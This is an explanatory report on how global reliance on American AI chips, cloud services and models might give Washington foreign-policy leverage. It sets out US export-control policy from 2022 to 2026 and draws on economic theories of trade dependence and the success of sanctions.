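# Dependence on American AI as foreign policy leverage, and the case for and against chip export controls

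## The products, the suppliers and the policies in dispute

American companies design nearly all the chips that run advanced artificial intelligence, and they own a large share of the data centres that house those chips. Since October 2022 the United States government has tried to use that position in foreign policy. It restricts sales of the most powerful chips to China, on the theory that building strong AI depends on computing power. It promotes American chips, cloud services and AI models nearly everywhere else. Officials and companies who favour promotion often also argue that the more the world runs on American AI, the more influence Washington will have over other governments.

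A country depends on a supplier if it would be worse off without that supplier, even after turning to the best substitute. A government has leverage if it can change another government's decision by threatening to withhold something or by offering to supply it. How much leverage dependence creates varies with what the customer has bought, and the term "American AI" loosely covers several quite different purchases.

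### From the chip to the application

Engineers and officials speak of an "AI stack", meaning the layers an AI service depends on. Chips are at the bottom. Data centres and the cloud companies that rent them out come next, followed by the AI models and then the applications people use at work.

The standard AI chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia developed for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the company's turn towards AI to 2012, when researchers in Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in a photograph. A GPU does many calculations at once, which suits both training a model and running it afterwards. Few companies can manufacture one. Nvidia only designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. The chips also need a special fast memory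 that is in short supply. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design almost all the AI chips now used in data centres, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026). Three Nvidia products recur in the policy debate: Blackwell, a recent and powerful generation; the H200, from the generation before it; and the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market.

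Buyers of chips physically possess them, so servers already installed in a data center in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur keep working if Washington forbids the next shipment. But the owner can no longer expand or replace old chips with better ones.

Most customers don't buy chips but rent time on them from companies that run data centres, either by the hour or under contracts of several years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than half of the cloud market, according to Bresnick, and younger American firms known as "neoclouds" add to the American share. The capital required keeps most other companies out. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency figure of more than $400 billion in capital spending by five large technology companies in 2025, with a further 75% rise expected in 2026. A renter has a contract and any data it has stored with the operator, but no machine of its own to use if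 the operator ends the service.

Some arrangements fall between owning chips and renting them. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes a deal under which Qatar may receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the country's national AI company. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, so Qatar would host these chips without owning them. Opponents of such projects worry that the location would let a host government seize the building, or steal the models running inside it, if it thought the stakes were high enough.

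An AI model is a trained program, and training produces its weights, a very long list of numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. Foreign customers send in questions and get back answers, but their access depends on permission that can be withdrawn. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) describes brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. Other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, and no one can recall copies already downloaded.

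Applications are the top layer. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers Agentforce, a platform on which AI agents carry out office tasks using Salesforce's own models or other companies'. Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into office programs. Customers subscribe to these applications and, over time, build up records, routines and trained staff around them.

Customers can combine Chinese and American products at different layers. Bresnick reports that at least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon through its cloud service, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American firms such as Together AI and Fireworks run Chinese models on American chips, and Nvidia publishes technical guidance for this. A bank in São Paulo could therefore use a Chinese model running on Nvidia hardware in an American company's data centre. Bresnick sees a contradiction in Washington's strategy,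 because selling American chips helps Chinese developers find users for their models. Mixing layers also makes any single figure for the American share of world AI hard to interpret, because the share differs from layer to layer.

The Commerce Department has tried to sell the layers together through its American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American technology abroad. Each package had to contain hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security and applications (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American commercial diplomats offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu". The consortia behind them get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. On 30 November 2026 the department opened a second phase, in which companies can apply for single deals without offering the whole stack.

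The "SI" in the programme's current name stands for "Super Intelligence", but the products are the same as before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains in a footnote that an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with this term in official documents.

### What an export control does

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses, without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. The department also runs the programme for promoting American AI abroad.

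A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions. A licence requirement can amount to a ban or a formality, depending on how officials treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application. BIS has used case-by-case review since January 2026 for applications to sell the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China.

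Some controls apply to a destination, so listed chips cannot go to a given country without a licence. Others apply to a user or a use, wherever the chip is. Controls can also apply after the first sale. A Malaysian company may need a licence from Washington to send its American chips to a third country (a "re-export") or to transfer them to another firm in Malaysia (an "in-country transfer").

The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Factories in Asia make most AI chips and assemble the servers, so a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss them. Because practically every advanced chip factory uses American software and machinery, the rule covers even chips that have never been in the United States. The version for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope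 when it revised its rules in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

The purpose of all this is to limit compute, the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. American rules measure it by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers used

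Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. The chip performs about half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore prevents a designer from making a chip look stronger or weaker by quoting its speed at a different precision. TPP can also measure the capacity of whole data centres. The November 2026 rule on remote access, which means renting chips located in another country, applies above a total of 12 million TPP, or the capacity of about 760 H200s.

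### Sell, restrict or bargain

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, is the source of the usual division of the debate into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. The first camp wants to restrict exports, the second to sell widely, and the third to trade access for concessions. Winter-Levy drew these categories from three months of interviews with companies, academics and policymakers in the United States, and with officials and analysts in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore, Riyadh and elsewhere.

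Supporters of control would limit the most advanced chips and models to a few allies, namely the English-speaking intelligence partners, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and perhaps some other democracies. They would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The best-known statement of this view came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected AI to transform the balance of power within a few years and did not want its infrastructure in the hands of Gulf monarchies. Some people worried about AI safety reached the same conclusion because they thought a race between two countries already tempts both to cut corners, and a race among four or five would be worse.

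The diffusion camp drew support from business, especially software companies and investors such as Marc Andreessen. It made the economic argument that the country that enters a market early may keep it, because cloud services and business software are expensive to replace, and that American restrictions would let Chinese suppliers get there first. Jacob Helberg, whom Donald Trump had just picked for a senior State Department post, added the political argument that AI systems carry the values of the country that builds them. Some members of the camp accepted limited controls on chips, but almost none accepted controls on models.

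Under the strategy of leverage, Washington would sell chips to countries that accept its conditions. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI suggested a few conditions, all related to AI itself: secure data centres, reports of AI incidents, and checks on who rents large amounts of compute. Others would ask for more, such as distance from the Chinese company Huawei, votes at the United Nations or access for American forces. Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration was drifting towards this middle course and expected it to suit Trump as well. The difficulty is judging how much to ask for, since a government that underrates its chips will win few concessions and one that overrates them will lose the customer to China.

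Much of the disagreement stems from different forecasts about AI. People who expect sudden breakthroughs soon value even a short delay for China, while those who expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, care more about who will be selling it in twenty years. The camps also draw different conclusions from American firms' lead in chips, which may not last. The first camp concludes that China cannot yet replace what Washington withholds. The second sees a reason to sell quickly, and the third sees a reason to bargain while the chips are still scarce.

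Two years later the camps are still recognisable, though several of the people have moved. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes the clearest case for selling widely, and has an obvious commercial interest in doing so. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee three principles on 3 December: the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology; America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country; and open models deserve support because they matter to American innovation and let researchers examine AI for safety. The second principle partly concedes to supporters of restrictions, since it puts American customers ahead of foreign ones. David Sacks, who argued for market share as the White House's "AI czar", had left that post by June 2026. That month Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’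 warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported his warning that overregulation could make the country lose its lead of six to nine months.

Huang was speaking at a hearing about smuggled chips and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that lawmakers suspect of passing chips to China. Nearly all the senators who questioned him that day favored restrictions. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of any flow of advanced chips to China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security. In the House, Michael McCaul, a Republican, expects both parties to support chip legislation in the next Congress, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic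 alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Trump's own advisers are harder to classify. On 13 November Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delay in imposing controls. A week later he said in an interview that the "proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) makes clear that he meant Nvidia's older chips. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, promised tighter controls if the government confirms that some of the most advanced chips reached China,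 according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). The Commerce Department follows the third strategy. The Qatar deal trades chips for security conditions, including in-person and remote checks on who uses the data centres.

Outside government, some conservatives and former officials defend restrictions. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, accuse Washington of "protecting loopholes for China to exploit". The Steady State and Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, object that a government cannot try to win a race while equipping its competitor. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from London-based Chatham House, faults both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold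 or bargain with, when better software increasingly makes up for weaker hardware. It recommends controlling several layers of the AI stack at once, in coordination with allies, and advises those allies to be careful about relying on a stack they do not control.

These people disagree less than their slogans suggest. Winter-Levy warned at the start that the groupings were crude and that a person might restrict chips but not software. Most of today's participants would also sell to allies while holding back from China. Scott wants both strict controls and American companies that lead the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security included both aims in one sentence when it announced its latest rule, promising to promote American technology abroad and to keep sensitive technology from misuse (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). In August,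 the State Department launched a programme to speed trade in AI-related materials with allies, as PYMNTS reported in *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Helberg, who is at the department, has gone from urging the spread of American AI to defending the June curbs on Anthropic's models as a way to keep infrastructure safe.

Two narrower disputes remain. One is whether China should get chips about a generation behind the best. The other is how much the United States should ask of countries that are neither allies nor rivals, such as Malaysia or the Gulf states. Renting chips to Chinese companies abroad was also in dispute until November, when the administration decided to restrict it.

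### US policy from October 2022 to November 2026

Morrison Foerster gives the dates of the main BIS rules, and ABC News those of the decisions on the H200.

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS | Requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | BIS | Covers more chips and extends the licence requirement to further countries, some of them in the Middle East |
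| December 2024 | BIS | Adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | BIS | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries |
| April 2025 | Commerce Department | Requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 to China |
| May 2025 | BIS | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Trump administration | Agrees to license H20 sales to China |
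| July 2025 | President Trump | Signs Executive Order 14320 on exporting the American AI stack |
| December 2025 | President Trump | Announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States |
| January 2026 | BIS | Begins case-by-case review of licences for the H200 and similar chips |
| April 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Advances a group of export-control bills |
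| June 2026 | US government | Briefly restricts foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models |
| August 2026 | State Department | Launches a programme to speed trade in AI-related materials with allies |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce Department | Names the first 33 consortia in the American SI Exports Program |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS | Puts the remote-access rule into force and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |
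| 23 November 2026 | Commerce Department | Announces the deal for up to 300,000 chips for Qatar |

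## How dependence on a supplier becomes political influence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman used Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours in eastern Europe to explain how a country can gain power over others by trading with them. Trade gives a country goods it may need in a war, which Hirschman called the supply effect. It also gives the country power over its trading partners, because losing the trade would hurt them, and he called this the influence effect.

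This kind of influence depends on one country needing the trade much more than the other. Germany accounted for a large share of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria hardly mattered to the German economy, so a break would have badly hurt only Bulgaria. Hirschman advised small countries not to let any one great power take too large a share of their trade, and he devised a concentration index to measure the danger. Competition authorities now use a version of it to judge mergers.

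### When a government gives in

A government can be badly dependent on a supplier and still refuse what the supplier's government wants. Suppose Washington threatens to stop chip sales to a country unless it removes Huawei equipment from its telephone networks. That country's leaders have to weigh a loss that may never come against a cost they would certainly bear. In the simplest version, they give way when

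p × L > C

Here p is the chance the dependent country's government assigns to a cut-off, L is what it would lose in a cut-off, and C is what it would lose by conceding, counting political embarrassment as well as money. If L is $10 billion and p is 30%, the expected loss is $3 billion, so the government will replace the equipment if C is less than $3 billion. Doubling the country's dependence would strengthen the threat as much as doubling the chance the government assigns to Washington carrying it out.

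The inequality applies only if giving in removes the danger. If the leaders think Washington might cut them off anyway, with probability q, then conceding only lowers the risk from p to q, and the condition becomes (p − q) × L > C. With p at 30% and q at 20%, a concession is worth $1 billion instead of $3 billion. A supplier that has broken its word before will therefore gain less influence from the same market position.

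Cutting off a customer also hurts the United States. American companies lose sales, other customers become wary of relying on them, and a competitor gets a chance to replace them. Backing down does harm too, because the dispute remains and the next threat will be less convincing. A threat is credible only if carrying it out would hurt the sender less than backing down. If the target can see that it would hurt more, it will consider a cutoff very unlikely, and even the prospect of a very large loss won't make it give in.

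*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) combines the two sides in a bargaining model. Two governments in a trade crisis negotiate over a concession worth x. If they fail to agree, the target suffers political pressure Lᵢ at home and the sender suffers Lⱼ. The usual solution, which comes from the mathematician John Nash, picks the x that makes the product of the two sides' gains, (Lᵢ − x)(x + Lⱼ), as large as possible. That gives

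x = ½ (Lᵢ − Lⱼ)

In the model, if the target would lose 10 units from an embargo and the sender would lose 4, the target makes a concession worth 3. If both would lose 10, the target concedes nothing. The model also includes a social norm against giving in to foreigners, which lets supplies fall by a certain percentage before politicians feel any pressure. If the norm covers the first 10% and an embargo removes 30%, only the remaining 20 percentage points put pressure on politicians.

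These formulas treat a country as one person with one set of losses, but the minister who decides on Huawei does not run the company that loses its cloud contract. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) revives William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg's 1988 point that the political effect of sanctions depends on which domestic groups bear the pressure. A ruler can pass the shortage on to people who have no say in the decision. Washington can also choose whom to threaten. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that a foreign power can put pressure on a government to reach domestic firms over which it has little direct hold.

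### Market share and substitutes

How much a country would lose depends on how much it buys from American suppliers and how good the alternatives are. Trade economists often combine the two in a model of demand with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which a buyer splits its spending among suppliers of similar but not identical products. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily the buyer switches between suppliers. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to the others, the quantity the buyer purchases from it falls by about σ% relative to the others.

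In a CES model the cost P of one unit of the whole mix satisfies

P^(1−σ) = the sum, over all suppliers, of weight × price^(1−σ)

where the weight reflects how much the buyer values that supplier's product. Each supplier's part of this sum is equal to its share of the buyer's spending. Losing a supplier with share s removes a fraction s of the sum, so the new P^(1−σ) is (1−s) times the old one. Solving for the cost gives

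new cost ÷ old cost = (1−s)^(−1/(σ−1))

| Share of spending lost | Costs multiply by (σ = 3) | Costs multiply by (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| 80% | 2.24 | 1.50 |
| 95% | 4.47 | 2.11 |

A buyer that loses a supplier with an 80% share pays 124% more if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 3, but only 50% more if it is 5. So even if the usual figures for American market shares are right, they can't establish leverage unless we also know roughly how well other products could replace the American ones.

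The loss also rises steeply as dependence approaches 100%. With σ at 3, a buyer that cuts its dependence from 95% to 80% halves the multiplier it faces. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) builds its measure of power around this effect. It sets σ at 6 for goods and most services and at 1.78 for finance, where replacements are hard to find. With these values, losing the suppliers of 80% of a country's foreign goods raises the cost of its mix of foreign goods by 38%, even if the remaining suppliers charge the same as before. The same loss in finance makes the mix of foreign financial services almost eight times as expensive, and a 90% loss makes it about nineteen times as expensive. The United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90% of a country's imported financial services, so the model helps explain why Washington uses financial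 sanctions so often. It also implies that another provider with only a tenth of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. The estimates use 2019 trade data and broad sectors, so they include no separate figure for AI chips.

Applied to chips, the formula probably understates the loss in the first years, because it assumes the buyer can order as much as it likes from the remaining suppliers at the old price. But a rival with 5% of the market would have to increase its output twentyfold to replace one with 95%, and new chip factories take years to build. Clayton and colleagues say their analysis covers the medium run, which is long enough for a firm to rearrange its purchases but too short for a country to build a new industry. On the other hand, buyers who own their chips feel a cut-off later than those who rent them.

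The multiplier applies only to spending on the product in question. If a bank spends 2% of its budget on AI, doubling the price adds 2% to its total costs, which is too little to change a country's foreign policy. Losing a small input can still do great damage if other work stops without it, as happens with payments. How far this holds for AI depends on what people use it for. A hospital or an army that had reorganised itself around one company's models would suffer much more from losing them than a business that used AI to draft marketing copy.

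### Hubs in a network

Some suppliers are harder to leave than their market share suggests because they sell a connection to everyone else. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines why international finance and communications run through so few places. Newcomers to a network tend to join where most others already are, and each arrival makes the service more useful to the rest. The operators of the busiest points, or hubs, also learn more from the traffic. Eventually, a user gains little by leaving unless many others leave at the same time. Banks, for example, use the messaging system SWIFT largely because the banks they deal with use it.

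A government with legal authority over a network hub can collect information about the people whose business passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards could see every cell. It can also shut people out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes both as bargaining advantages that come from a position in a network.

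To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a government needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's operators obey. The United States and its allies had these in finance, so together they could monitor payments and block them. Farrell and Newman found that the US government could make American internet companies hand over information, but had no comparable laws or agencies for cutting other countries off from the internet.

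A country that controls a hub can change how foreign companies behave even when their governments object. When Donald Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and brought back sanctions, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, including some with no presence in the United States. They had to choose between doing business with Iran and keeping access to the American financial system. France's finance minister objected that America was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

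Farrell and Newman's theory excludes ordinary commodities with many suppliers, and it fits some layers of the AI stack better than others. The cloud comes closest to a hub, because its operator can both see who is renting and end the service. Installed chips are closer to the older kind of dependence that Hirschman described, since the owner can use them every day without going through the seller. The makers of open-weight models can't monitor downloaded copies or shut them off.

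Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who wrote the standard work on interdependence in the 1970s, doubted that hubs give so much power. They expected dependence to run in both directions, other hubs to emerge, and gaps in the network to fill over time. Farrell and Newman answer that the main economic networks have become more centralised and resist change in the short to medium term, but they accept that networks may change in the longer term. This matters for a policy meant to secure influence for decades.

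### Why threats work better on friends

In August 1990 the United Nations imposed some of the most severe sanctions in modern history on Iraq for invading Kuwait. They cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, but Saddam Hussein gave up no territory until an army drove him out. A year later the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to press it to stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, and the next government agreed to the freeze in return for the guarantees. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) starts from this contrast, in which the smaller economic loss produced the larger concession.

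Drezner's explanation is that governments consider future disputes. A target that expects many more disputes with the sender knows that any concession will strengthen an opponent, and that a reputation for yielding will invite further demands. A friendly government expects few such disputes, so it can focus on what it would gain or lose immediately. In the inequality above, hostility raises C. Iraq's L was enormous, but Saddam Hussein thought yielding to the United States would be even worse.

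Governments are more willing to sanction adversaries than friends. A government will sanction an adversary even if it loses nearly as much as the target does, because hurting a rival has some value in itself. It will threaten a friend only when the friend stands to lose much more than it does. Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* therefore predicts that friends make significant concessions when the gap in losses is large, and that no one threatens them when it is small. Adversaries make moderate concessions when the gap is large and minor ones when it is small. The paradox is that governments use sanctions most often against adversaries, who concede less under the same pressure.

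The model is obviously weak on domestic politics. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* objects that Drezner treats each government as a single rational person, with no business lobby, civil society or factions. In the Israeli case, Shamir never gave in on the settlements. The pressure worked because voters replaced him in an election, and the theory leaves elections out. The argument about future quarrels may still be right, but it doesn't by itself explain why American pressure could bring down one leader and not the other.

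For American AI, Drezner's argument implies that dependence is most useful against the countries Washington has least reason to threaten. A friendly government that runs its ministries on American cloud services would lose a lot if it were cut off and fairly little by conceding. China expects decades of rivalry, so it would lose a lot by conceding, and selling it more chips would make a cutoff more damaging without changing that. An ally that receives several threats in a few years may also begin to expect more, and it would then have more to lose by conceding.

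The loan guarantees were also something Israel wanted and did not yet have. The same is often true of new chips, since a government planning a large data centre may care more about getting the next shipment than about losing the chips it has. A supplying country can therefore gain leverage by offering chips before the recipient depends on it. This also avoids the awkwardness of punishing a friendly government, though the offer loses its value once another supplier can match it.

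### How often economic sanctions succeed

Economic sanctions are the closest precedent for threats of this kind. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) collected 174 cases from 1914 to 2000 and concluded, as in earlier editions, that sanctions achieve their aim about a third of the time. Their 1990 edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed those 40 and accepted only 5, which would make the success rate 4%.

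Hufbauer and colleagues scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a "somewhat successful" result with a "modest contribution" from sanctions was enough. Pape used a stricter test, counting a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more credible.

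Pape struck out the largest group, 18 cases, because he thought force had ended them. For instance, India blockaded the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948, but then its army conquered the state in four days. He found no real concession in 8 more cases, classed 6 as trade disputes, and couldn't decide on 3. Most of the disagreement is about how much credit sanctions deserve when soldiers or coup plotters were also involved. Restoring those 18 cases alone would raise his count of successes from 5 to 23, or 20% of the total.

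Some of Pape's decisions about which cases count as successes are open to argument. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 mainly to a Soviet nuclear threat, while many historians give more weight to American pressure on the pound. If they are right, Suez was a success for economic pressure and a striking example of coercion between allies. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, answered Pape in the same journal, and he replied with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Later writers have tended to accept higher success rates than Pape's. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports an academic consensus that sanctions produce some meaningful change of behaviour in about 40% of cases, though this is a looser standard of success than either Pape's or Hufbauer's.

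A list of sanctions also leaves out threats that succeeded before any sanctions were imposed. A government that intends to give in has every reason to do so before sanctions begin, so the recorded cases are disproportionately those in which the target had already decided to hold out. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* describes a dataset that includes threats as well as sanctions for this reason, and notes that early studies had concentrated on cases that were prominent because they had dragged on. Influence over friendly governments is even harder to count. A minister may quietly drop a Chinese supplier to avoid trouble with Washington without ever receiving a threat, but an American official can also claim credit for a decision the minister would have made anyway.

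Even so, there is little evidence that economic pain reliably makes governments comply. Yoto Yotov, an economist who helped build a large database of sanctions at Drexel University, told The New York Times (2022) that sanctions are "economically very, very painful" but don't necessarily achieve their goals. By Drexel's count, the United States has imposed 42% of the sanctions in place since 1950, so inexperience can't explain the failures. Pape thinks nationalism is a large part of the reason, because people will put up with a lot to avoid giving in to foreigners. He adds that modern states are good at finding substitutes, and that unpopular rulers can shift the burden onto their opponents.

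None of these success rates applies directly to the controls on chips for China. Pape distinguishes sanctions, which aim to change a government's decisions, from a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in its armed forces. A government imposing such an embargo doesn't offer to lift it if the target changes its behavior. An embargo on chips for China succeeds if the country ends up with less computing power, and weaker AI, than it would otherwise have had, even if it concedes nothing. A government can restrict the same chips for either purpose, but if it means to deny them to a rival, it can't also sell them to that rival in exchange for concessions.

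### Why coercion drives customers away

A buyer that expects threats will prepare for them. Clayton and colleagues model this as a game in three steps. Governments first decide how far to tax, subsidise or restrict their firms' use of foreign and domestic suppliers. The dominant country, which they call the hegemon, then makes demands of foreign firms and threatens to cut off those that refuse. Finally, each firm accepts if complying would cost it no more than losing access. This is the condition p × L > C for a threat that is certain to be carried out.

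A hegemon's power over a firm is the gap between what the firm earns with the hegemon's products and what it would earn without them. The hegemon can widen the gap by improving its own products or by making the alternatives worse. Cheap exports do both because they attract foreign buyers and discourage anyone from building a rival industry. Clayton and colleagues use this to explain why China might subsidise its manufactured exports. The same reasoning supports the American case for selling AI widely and early, before other suppliers reach the scale they need to compete.

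The customer's government cares about what its firms would earn if they refused the hegemon's demands. In the simplest version of the model, the hegemon takes the whole benefit of the relationship, so the customer ends up no better off than it would have been alone. Every purchase from the hegemon also keeps the domestic supplier small and inefficient, which makes refusal more expensive. The government's best response in the model is to subsidise the home product and ban the hegemon's. If all governments do this, they lose the advantages of a shared system and end up poorer than if there had been no hegemon to guard against.

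Clayton and colleagues call that result stark, and it depends on the hegemon being able to take everything. In their more general version, countries reduce their reliance on the hegemon without ending it. Partial escape is also fairly cheap because the CES formula is steep, so the first few percentage points of diversification remove most of the danger. A government can keep buying mostly American AI and subsidise one credible alternative. The model predicts that threats will push dependent countries to diversify, though one would have to look at their recent policies to see how far they have done so.

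In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his own early work for describing how unequal trade creates dominance without asking what might undo it. He argued that the dependent country has a great deal at stake in the relationship and gives it close attention, while the dominant country has many other concerns. This difference can help the weaker country reduce its dependence. Farrell and Newman would reply that a single customer cannot easily replace a hub, however much attention it gives the problem. Their case is stronger where a service is valuable because everyone uses it, but Hirschman's later view seems more accurate where a government can simply buy another company's servers.

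Clayton and colleagues also find that a hegemon can gain power by promising to use less of it. If customers know that it will take only part of the benefit, they have less reason to build alternatives, so its network grows, which can leave it better off. This works only if the hegemon binds itself in advance, such as through an international organisation, because it will be tempted to demand more once customers depend on it. American rules on AI chips have so far offered buyers little such assurance. For example, the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule about four months after issuing it.

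## What the market-share argument assumes

In 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, summed up the case for selling American AI as widely as possible: "Winning the AI race = market share." Laura Hiscott quotes him in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), which argues against him. At a conference that September, Krishnan described the race as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He thought both economic dominance and national security depended on it. A day earlier he had urged another audience to "make sure the world is using the American" stack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025).

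David Sacks, then Krishnan's superior, wrote on X that China was exporting "Huawei chips + DeepSeek models to the Global South", and warned that America would lose much of the world unless its products were just as easy to buy. Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology.

None of these statements explains why a large share should last. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gives the reason: "The country with the largest ecosystem will win." Once many developers know a company's tools and many programs work with its products, the next customer has more reason to choose that company. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, calls this a flywheel because wide use also helps sellers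 improve their products. He thinks the United States has only a couple of years to make other countries reliant on its stack before China can export a complete one of its own.

The market-share argument assumes that American firms have a large share of the market for something foreign customers would be worse off without. It also assumes that customers who buy one layer of the AI stack from American firms, such as chips, tend to buy the other layers from them too, and would find it expensive to switch. China must be unable to offer an equivalent. American firms must also sell to the countries Washington wants to influence, on terms that leave the US government something to withhold.

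### The American share, layer by layer

Nvidia has roughly 85% of the world market for GPUs, according to Fortune (2026). Its share of all AI computing power is lower, a little over 60% according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), because Google and Amazon design AI chips that aren't GPUs. The difference should matter little to the US government, since all three companies are American. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

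Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses customs records to estimate how much computing power each country has acquired. It estimates that 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

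Such figures prove American dominance in building AI, but they are poor evidence of foreign dependence. Countries other than the United States and China have together acquired about 18% of the computing power, and chip sales could make them dependent only through that part. A rising American share means that a smaller part of the new chips went abroad. Foreigners can also become dependent by renting computers in Virginia or Texas, so the cloud figures matter more for measuring dependence.

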